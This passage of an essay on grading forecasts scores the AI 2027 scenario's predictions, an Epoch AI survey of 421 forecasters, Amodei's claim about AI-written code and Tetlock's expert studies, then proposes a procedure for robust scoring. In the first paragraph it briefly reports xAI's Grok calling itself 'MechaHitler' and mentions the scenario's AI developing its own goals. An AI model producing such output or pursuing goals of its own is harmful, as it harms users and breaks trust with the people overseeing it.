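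The group gives most of the other predictions a qualified yes. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would take instructions through the workplace chat apps Slack and Teams. The group did not see this happen especially often, but considers the prediction correct in spirit because people were giving agents more independence. The scenario also predicted that no incident in normal use would be as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The group lists a possible counterexample, in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had excluded behaviour that users encouraged, and this incident involved both normal use and user encouragement. The one clear error is the scenario's claim that OpenBrain's rivals were 3 to 9 months behind, when the real gap between the top US companies was 0 to 2 months.

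A lenient scorer who rejects only that passage gets 8 out of 9, or 89%. A strict scorer who accepts only the passages without reservations, and excludes the one that was already true, gets 2 out of 8, or 25%. The group's summary, that most of these predictions are on pace, is closer to the lenient reading.

Readers questioned some of the verdicts. One asked how the group could grade the size of the lead without saying which company was ahead. The same reader had taken "frequently updated" to mean something like retraining on the news every day or week, and would have given that passage a B or B−. The passage mentions only newer versions with additional data or fixes, which supports the group's reading, but it doesn't define "frequently".

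It is also debatable how many of these details were predictions. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in an interview on the podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026) that he and his co-authors wrote what they thought most likely on the main points, such as the overall timeline and whether the AI would share human goals, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. He recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the scenario's AI develops, so it would be unfair to grade that detail as a confident forecast.

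Lifland also explains why they couldn't write down the most likely event for each month. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any given month is that it doesn't happen. But over 33 months, the chance of at least one such event is $1-0.97^{33}$, or 63%. A scenario would therefore be too calm without such an event, even though any it includes will almost certainly be the wrong one.

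### Pace compared with hits and misses

The numerical predictions can also be graded as hits or misses. The table leaves out computing power, which the group considers mostly on pace. Its first two rows use the simple calculations above.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened | Pace | Strict verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 19% | Miss |
| A company worth $500 billion in June | October | 33% | Miss |
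| Leading company's annualized revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion | Over 100% | Hit |
| 80% time horizon | Slightly ahead of the model, behind the published graph | 104% or 66% | Hit or miss |
| Uplift to AI research | Behind | Low | Miss |

The hit rate is 40% if the time horizon counts as a hit and 20% if it doesn't. Neither figure is a good measure of how wrong the scenario was, because if every quantity had moved at 95% of the predicted pace, the hit rate would be zero even though the scenario would have been very accurate.

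The average pace has the opposite weakness, because errors in different directions cancel out. If half of a forecast's quantities come in at 50% and half at 150%, the average is a perfect 100% even though every prediction was badly wrong. The average shows whether a forecaster was too fast or too slow overall, which is what you need to adjust the dates. To judge accuracy, a scorer should also report the typical size of the errors.

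Expressing progress as a pace can also make a short delay look more serious. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that everything the scenario had timed for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and described progress as weeks behind, not months. But the scenario was only about six months old by then, and had covered five months of its story. That is a pace of 83%, at which the takeoff would start about four months late.

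### The second grading

The group graded the scenario again in the summer of 2026. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures and the type of average, and uses 75% for its main calculation. An AI that can take over coding at a leading company would arrive in mid-2027 at the 75% pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

Some of the rise from 65% may come from changes in the grading. The group dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly done well. It also left out a prediction about the leading Chinese company's computing budget because it had too little data. It estimated uplift separately for public and internal AI systems, where it had previously compared a single estimate with both predictions. Dropping old predictions makes sense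 for measuring the current speed of AI, but they still belong in the authors' track record. Grading the same predictions at both dates would show how much actual progress had caught up with them.

The worst error was about how many Americans consider AI an important issue. The chosen survey showed no increase, but AI seems much more prominent to the authors than it did a year earlier, so they wonder whether they should have picked a different measure. A commenter replied that the prediction was wrong in substance as well as on the chosen measure, and that the authors' impression is biased because they mostly hear from people who already care about AI. The authors agreed that readers with no other evidence should trust the survey over the authors' impressions.

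They also mentioned a suggestion to exclude this measure, since AI doesn't improve faster when the public pays attention to it. Excluding it is reasonable for estimating timelines, and the commenter accepted the suggestion. But the suggestion came after the measure had turned out to be the worst, and excluding it would raise the calculated pace. A scorer can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which predictions are about capabilities and which are about society.

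The authors also assessed the scenario qualitatively. They thought its account of early 2026 held up well, but called its account of mid-2026 "more of a miss". The Chinese government doesn't seem to have merged the country's AI projects, and the authors don't think the leading US companies are as secure as OpenBrain was supposed to be. These judgments don't affect the 75%, which covers only the numerical predictions.

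### How 421 forecasters did on 2025

Unlike a single scenario, a survey shows whether many people made the same mistakes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. The AI Digest website had recruited most of them through X and its newsletter. The respondents weren't typical experts. Of the 73% who reported professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

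The last column applies the same pace calculation to their median forecasts. Above 100% means that they expected too little change.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual change as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
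| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

Across the five benchmarks, the average is 115%, so even this optimistic group slightly underestimated progress. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, where both the group and *AI 2027* forecast scores that were too high. Epoch AI found this puzzling and doubted that faulty questions were holding scores down. OpenAI has since said that the benchmark is a poor measure of coding ability because some tests are flawed and models saw some of the problems in training. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that AI coding progressed more slowly than forecast.

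The starting value also matters. The survey first gave the best SWE-bench score as 55% and updated it a few weeks later, after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Measured from 55%, the actual gain was 78% of the forecast gain. The RE-Bench outcome is uncertain too, because it comes from one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have done better.

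The forecasters' biggest error was on revenue. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, and the three companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion. The outdated figure can therefore explain only about $3 billion of the $14 billion error. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold that year, which almost nobody expected.

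Another set of questions was about whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, so the Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time.

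A fourth question, about persuasion, had a median forecast of 40%, but OpenAI removed the category, which voided the question. If the organisers had resolved it as "no", because the rating never rose, the average score would have improved to 0.233. The same forecasts would then have beaten a forecast of 50% on every question. Four questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for signs that AI progress had surprised its panel, by asking the same question in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. The question was how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. Both experts and superforecasters raised their estimates. This suggests that nine months of AI progress had exceeded their expectations, but it doesn't show that either set of estimates is accurate. Further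 upward revisions would be better evidence that the panel's earlier forecasts were too low.

### Annual lists

A grade can be generous even when the prediction looks precise. The 2025 edition of the State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the US labs on a major leaderboard. The State of AI Report (2026) grades this as a hit because Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached first place on a web development leaderboard in July. It notes that the model led on a single task, not overall. The prediction's wording allows this grade, but a reader who took the prediction to mean that China would lead in AI would grade it a miss.

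*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a format that makes overconfidence easier to detect. For each of five subjects, including video, game design and mathematics, it names one task that AI has, by the author's estimate, about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities are right, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Success on all ten would suggest that the forecasts were too pessimistic, and success on only one or two would suggest that they were too optimistic.

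Grading forecasts that have already come due still takes judgement. One of the easier tasks was for an AI to match an ordinary ten-year-old at Pokémon or a game of comparable difficulty. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red, but it took about 112,000 steps. A slow child can also finish the game, so whether the AI matched a ten-year-old depends on whether the grader counts speed.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

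Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, owes part of his reputation as a forecaster to "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario he wrote in 2021. The author note that he and Lifland published with *AI 2027* says that his previous AI predictions "have held up well". But he has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared in the 2021 scenario.

These statements are compatible, because "held up well" doesn't specify what share of the scenario's claims came true. To calculate that share, a scorer would first have to list the claims. One miss out of 50 would barely change the score, but it would matter more if the scenario's picture of society depended on that claim.

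The scorer would also need a baseline from 2021. Much of what the scenario describes may seem obvious now, but few people were following language models closely then. The best baseline would be what well-informed researchers expected at the time. If they expected much the same, the scenario shows that Kokotajlo understood the field, but not that he could forecast it better than his colleagues.

### Ninety percent of whose code?

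Dario Amodei's forecast about code is short, yet people still disagree about how to grade it. In March 2025 he said that in three to six months we would be in a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that within twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. The first part came due in September 2025. jessicata graded it as false in the relevant sense, while a commenter defended lines of code as a natural measure.

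"The code" in Amodei's forecast could mean the code at Anthropic, at AI companies in general, or everywhere. If AI writes 90% of the code at a few companies that produce 1% of the world's code, and 30% everywhere else, its worldwide share is only 30.6%. Amodei didn't limit the forecast to his own company, so the broad reading is the natural one. A scorer who accepts figures from Anthropic alone is grading an easier claim.

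"Writing" is just as ambiguous. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for 100 lines, deletes 60, rewrites 20 of the remaining 40, and adds 10 of their own. Together they produced 130 lines, 100 of which (77%) came from the AI. The finished program has 50 lines. The AI drafted 40 of them (80%), but only 20 (40%) are exactly as it wrote them.

A stricter reading is that AI does 90% of the work of programming. If people's coding time fell by 90%, they would work ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff reported a median speed-up of 2x around the turn of the year and an average of 4x in April 2026, which correspond to saving 50% and 75% of the time. These are self-reports, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* says they are probably too high. So on this reading the forecast failed even at Anthropic, and was still false months after the deadline.

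The verdict matters because Anthropic has also predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at around 6%. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says a more precise one with intermediate predictions would have been better. The 90% forecast could have served as an intermediate prediction if Amodei had said whose code he meant and how to count it.

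### What short-range accuracy says about timelines

The Epoch AI survey allows a direct comparison of short-range accuracy between people with different AI timelines. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected them later. Those with later timelines were slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

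This makes sense because people can agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ crucially on how much benchmark progress indicates progress towards AGI. If both expect a benchmark to reach 80%, that result can't be evidence for one view over the other.

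Suppose a result was 1.2 times as likely on the short-timeline view as on the long one. Ten such independent results would multiply the odds by $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$ and raise a reader's probability for the short-timeline view from 50% to 86%. But benchmark scores tend to rise together. If the ten results provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, the odds are multiplied by 1.44, and the probability rises to 59%.

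*AI 2027* is also hard to grade early because its account of 2025 and 2026 is mostly about AI getting steadily better at coding, while its best-known claim is that automated research then speeds up AI progress in 2027. Someone who expects steady improvement without that acceleration could have predicted much the same for the first two years. AI Futures Project acknowledges this, and expects that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to be very confident about whether takeoff will begin in 2027.

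Uplift should be more informative, since the explosion depends on AI speeding up AI research, but it is also the quantity with the worst data. The group's summer update includes a simple forecast in which uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate until coding is fully automated. Kokotajlo's estimates are a present speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and 20x at full automation. The time remaining is then

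$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}.$$

The same formula gives 44 months if the present speed-up is 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and 13 months if it is the 4x from Anthropic's survey. So the estimate of how much AI helps programmers today can change the forecast by about two and a half years, far more than changing the pace from 65% to 75% does.

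Kokotajlo is struck that extrapolating uplift, revenue and time horizons gives nearly the same date, and that the pace of *AI 2027* roughly agrees. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the methods aren't fully independent, because the same people chose the inputs for all of them. The update says they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results.

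Agreement from other forecasters isn't an outcome either. *Situational Awareness* (2026), which scores Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of the same name, notes that expert median forecasts for AGI moved from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years, closer to his view that 2027 is "strikingly plausible". If those experts changed their minds because of benchmark results and revenue that Aschenbrenner had predicted, he deserves credit for those predictions, but crediting him for the experts' new opinions as well would count the same evidence twice.

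## Testing and reporting how far the result depends on the choices

People still disagree about whose code Amodei meant, and more argument is unlikely to settle the question. A scorer can instead calculate the result under every defensible reading and see how much it changes. Sometimes it barely changes, in which case the disagreement doesn't need to be resolved.

Suppose a forecaster makes ten claims, with four clear hits, three clear misses, two near misses and one claim whose outcome is ambiguous. The table gives the hit rate under four rules for the near misses and three for the ambiguous claim.

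| Rule for near misses | Ambiguous claim counts as a miss | Ambiguous claim gets half credit | Scorer drops the ambiguous claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as misses | 40% | 45% | 44% |
| Drop them | 50% | 56% | 57% |
| Give them half credit | 50% | 55% | 56% |
| Count them as hits | 60% | 65% | 67% |

The hit rate ranges from 40% to 67%, depending on the coding choices. Switching from the strictest to the most lenient rule for near misses raises it by at least 20 percentage points in every column, while how the ambiguous claim is coded changes it by no more than about 7. Any extra time spent on this forecaster would therefore be best used on the near misses.

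Counting the ambiguous claim as a hit would raise the top figure to 70%, but the table has no column for this. Forecasters are responsible for making claims that people can check, so it is hard to justify giving full credit for an uncheckable one.

### Tetlock's experts and their objections

Philip Tetlock tested his own results in this way, on a much larger scale, in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had seen how generously experts grade themselves. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that nobody expected Mikhail Gorbachev to reform the Soviet Union so radically, yet nearly everyone felt afterwards that they had been right in some way. *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's first chapter, describes similar reactions after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some supporters of the war said the weapons of mass destruction would still turn up, and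 others said overestimating Saddam Hussein's arsenal had been the right mistake to make.

Tetlock asked many experts many questions and applied the same scoring rules to everyone, expecting the peculiarities of individual cases to cancel out. This works for random errors, but asking more questions doesn't correct for a scoring rule that favours one type of forecaster, so the rules needed testing too.

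The study ran from 1984 to 2003 and had 284 participants, who typically held a doctorate and had about 12 years of experience. On each question they divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock measured their calibration and discrimination and compared their scores with those of a "chimp" that gives each outcome a one-in-three chance. An article quoted in *the dismal performance* (2010) puts the number of predictions at 82,361, while other accounts give about 28,000. The first figure is roughly three times the second, probably because it counts the probability for each of the three outcomes as a separate prediction.

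Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts barely beat random guessing. They did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but worse than simple rules that assume the recent past will continue. Experience made little difference, but style of thinking mattered. Using labels borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, from "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination.

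The experts objected to the scoring, so Tetlock rescored the forecasts to see whether adjusting for their objections would close the gap. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, *Expert Political Judgment*, gives the direction of each adjustment's effect but not its size.

| Objection | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some questions were harder than others | Credit for difficulty | Both groups improved, and hedgehogs didn't catch up |
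| Some errors are less costly than others | Correction for exaggerating the chance of change | No reasonable correction closed the gap |
| Bold forecasts deserve more credit when they are right | Bonus for correct forecasts of 0% or 100% | Hedgehogs made more of these forecasts, but got too many wrong to catch up |
| The scorer got the outcome wrong | Allowance for disputed outcomes | Both groups disputed outcomes about equally often, so hedgehogs didn't catch up |
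| The forecast was almost right, or right but early | Partial credit | Hedgehogs gained more, but only implausibly large credit closed the gap |

The result for difficulty is not surprising, because when two forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting each question's difficulty from both of their scores doesn't change the difference between them. The adjustment can change the gap only if they answered different questions or if it gives them different credit for the same question. *An IRT forecasting model*, a later study of Good Judgment Project volunteers by Bo, Budescu and colleagues, found that estimates of skill that allow for difficulty correlate highly with plain Brier scores.

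A more serious objection is that people sometimes have good reason to prefer one kind of error because it does less harm. Suppose a hawk warns of ten threats, of which three are real, and a dove warns of none. The hawk makes seven errors and the dove makes three, but the hawk still does less harm if missing a real threat is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. But hedgehogs included extreme optimists as well as extreme pessimists, and both exaggerated the chance of change. Reducing the penalty for false alarms about war would probably improve the pessimists' scores but not the optimists'.

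Tetlock called the partial credit a "fuzzy-set" adjustment because it treats an outcome as a matter of degree. If an expert gives a coup a 90% chance and it narrowly fails, coding the outcome as 0.3 instead of 0 reduces the squared error from 0.81 to 0.36. Hedgehogs benefit more than foxes because they have more misses to excuse and make excuses more often. LeCompte reports that after a wrong forecast, hedgehogs made 19% and foxes 59% of the change in view required by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence.

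A scorer can calculate how much credit would be enough to close a gap. If two forecasters make the same number of claims, with $H_1$ and $H_2$ hits and $N_1$ and $N_2$ near misses, their hit rates are equal when each near miss earns

$$c^* = \frac{H_1-H_2}{N_2-N_1}.$$

Suppose a fox and a hedgehog each make 100 claims. The fox has 70 hits and 10 near misses, and the hedgehog has 60 hits and 20 near misses. Then $c^* = 10/10 = 1$, so the hedgehog ties the fox only if a near miss counts as much as a hit. If only the hedgehog gets partial credit, it needs just half a point per near miss to tie.

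Tetlock's experts wanted something like the one-sided version. Collins says they commonly excused their own errors as near misses, but almost none of them excused their rivals' errors this way. *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) had found that experts accepted that history had nearly gone differently when this excused their failed forecasts, and rejected the idea when it challenged their view of the past. A fair adjustment therefore has to take some credit away from correct forecasts that nearly failed.

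Scorers who give credit for predictions that come true late also need to set a time limit. *Forecasting Tournaments* describes the defence that the event "will happen eventually", which no outcome can refute. Luu gives the example of Kurzweil, who in 2001 expected that by 2011 life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, and by 2016 had moved the date to 2029.

Tetlock decided how much credit was implausible, and hedgehogs might disagree. If scorers publish $c^*$, readers can judge for themselves how much is implausible.

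### What the questions left out

Rescoring can't fix a problem with the choice of questions. Tetlock required his questions to pass his "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* that this removed the questions on which experts agree and are therefore most reliable. In Econlib (2007) he describes the remaining questions as too hard for experts and too easy for chimps, which stand for random guessing. Collins adds that the fixed answers also helped the chimp, because they excluded absurd forecasts such as GDP growing by a million per cent.

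Adding easy questions can change how far experts beat the chimp without changing Tetlock's finding that foxes beat hedgehogs. Suppose hedgehogs average 0.64 and foxes 0.56 on three-outcome questions, where the chimp always scores 0.667 on Brier's 0-to-2 scale. If we add an equal number of easy three-outcome questions that every expert answers perfectly, hedgehogs improve to 0.32 and foxes to 0.28, while the chimp stays at 0.667. Both groups now beat the chimp easily, and foxes are still ahead of hedgehogs, though by half as much.

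Caplan's objection counts strongly against the claim that experts are barely better than chance, but only weakly against the claim that foxes are better than hedgehogs. It also does little to help experts in a comparison with simple rules that extend recent trends, since those rules would probably get most of the easy questions right too. Collins considers those rules the proper baseline.

Another objection could in principle reverse the ranking. Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011) discusses the view that hedgehogs do best on conditional forecasts, such as how much GDP would change after a big stimulus. Dan Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) to a defence of hedgehogs by the economist John Cochrane. They said that the 2005 book or a 2010 symposium had already covered each of his arguments. New forecasts on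 conditional questions would be more convincing than further debate about the old forecasts.

### When a ranking survives

Coding choices can change everyone's score without changing who is ahead. Suppose forecaster A made the ten claims in the first table. Forecaster B has three hits, four misses, two near misses and one ambiguous claim, and forecaster C has five hits and five misses.

| Rule | A | B | C |
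|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses and ambiguous claims count as misses | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Near misses get half credit, ambiguous claims count as misses | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Near misses count as hits, scorer drops ambiguous claims | 67% | 56% | 50% |

A beats B under all twelve combinations of rules, but a reader who saw only their ranges could miss this, because A's range of 40% to 67% overlaps with B's range of 30% to 56%. The scores overlap only when A is scored strictly and B leniently. Scorers should therefore compare forecasters under one combination of rules at a time and report how often each is ahead.

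The ranking of A and C does depend on the rule for near misses, because A has some and C has none. By the formula above, they tie when a near miss earns half a point. In general, a choice can change a ranking when it affects one forecaster's claims more than another's and their scores are close.

To see how much the choice of proper scoring rule can change a ranking, Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared ten people who had all answered the same 21 yes/no questions about world events. They used a family of rules in which a forecast of $f$ receives a penalty of

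$$\int_f^1 (1-t)\,\omega(t)\,dt \ \text{ if the event happens, and } \int_0^f t\,\omega(t)\,dt \ \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

The function $\omega(t)$ sets how much each part of the probability scale matters. Setting $\omega(t)=1$ gives half the Brier score, which ranks people the same way as the Brier score itself. Setting $\omega(t)=1/[t(1-t)]$, which is largest near 0 and 1, gives the log score. Merkle and Steyvers also tried $\omega(t)=t^8(1-t)^2$, which peaks at 80% and so emphasises high-probability forecasts.

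The rankings of the ten people by Brier score and log score had a correlation of only 0.15, where 1 means the same order. One person came third on the Brier score and last on the log score, after making extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. The third rule's ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the Brier ranking, but its winner had come sixth on the Brier score. That person accounts for most of the difference between those two rankings. Even a high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that two rules will put the same person first. The group was small, though, and earlier researchers had usually found that popular scoring rules give similar rankings.

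Tetlock's gap between foxes and hedgehogs also depends on whether the scorer grades individuals or groups. Collins reports that the hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes'. The hedgehog average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the fox average beat about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs make extreme errors in opposite directions, and averaging cancels them. If one hedgehog gives an event 100% and another gives it 0%, their yes/no Brier scores average 0.50, but their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Two foxes at 60% and 40% have scores that average 0.26, and their average forecast also scores 0.25. Foxes are the better choice for someone consulting one expert, but their advantage may disappear for someone who can average a whole panel's forecasts.

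The result also depends on how the organiser splits a question. Tetlock asked some experts about the break-up of Canada, first as a simple question and then as a set of detailed scenarios involving elections, a referendum and the economy. The scenario probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.58, and 2.09 among foxes. Foxes stayed more accurate than hedgehogs under the scoring changes that hedgehogs had asked for, but were only as accurate as hedgehogs after the experts adjusted their own forecasts to add up to 1.

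### A procedure for scorers

1. Write the codebook before looking up any outcomes. For each choice, name the main rule and the alternatives that would also be defensible.
2. Pilot the codebook on about 20 claims and rewrite any rule that two people apply differently. Then freeze the rules and regrade the pilot claims from the start, or leave them out.
3. Have one person extract the claims and assign probabilities to the hedged ones. Then give the claims to two raters who can't see the author's name, the probabilities or each other's grades.
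4. Keep both raters' original grades when a third person settles their disagreements, and report the kappa.
5. Publish a row for every claim, including the excluded ones, with the original passage, its source and date, the grades, the evidence and the reason for any exclusion.
6. Calculate the score under every defensible combination of rules. Report the main result, the full range and the choice that moves the result most.

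The first step is difficult when the scorer already knows roughly what happened, as most people grading old predictions do, but partial precautions still help. For example, Luu avoided reading other people's evaluations of forecasting methods until he had finished grading and had written 98% of his article, so their conclusions couldn't influence his grades.

The last step is less work than it sounds, because a spreadsheet can calculate the result for every combination of choices from the claim-level data. Four rules for near misses, three for ambiguous claims, two ways of splitting sentences and two readings of "likely" make 48 combinations. To find which choice affects the result most, the scorer can change one rule at a time and compare the results. The choices interact, so it is worth repeating this from more than one starting combination.

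Scorers also have to decide which combinations are defensible, and they can make a result look fragile by including absurd rules or robust by leaving out reasonable ones. A good test is whether someone could have argued for a rule before knowing which forecasters it would help.

If the main rule for the ten claims at the start gives half credit to near misses and counts ambiguous claims as misses, the scorer could report: "The hit rate is 50%, and between 40% and 67% under other reasonable rules. It depends most on how near misses are scored." This range covers only the coding choices. The scorer should separately report the standard error from chance, which is about 16 percentage points with ten claims.

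### Signs of a poor scoring

Some faults prevent readers from checking an accuracy figure, even if the figure happens to be right.

- There is no denominator, so readers can't tell how many predictions the hits came from.
- There is no list of excluded claims, so readers can't tell whether the scorer dropped a claim because it was vague or because it was wrong.
- The forecaster is the only grader. Many of Tetlock's experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had, so even an honest forecaster may grade a better forecast than the one they made.
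- The scorer merged categories after seeing the results. Combining near misses with hits raises the ten-claim forecaster from 40% to 60%, and readers who see only the merged category can't undo it.
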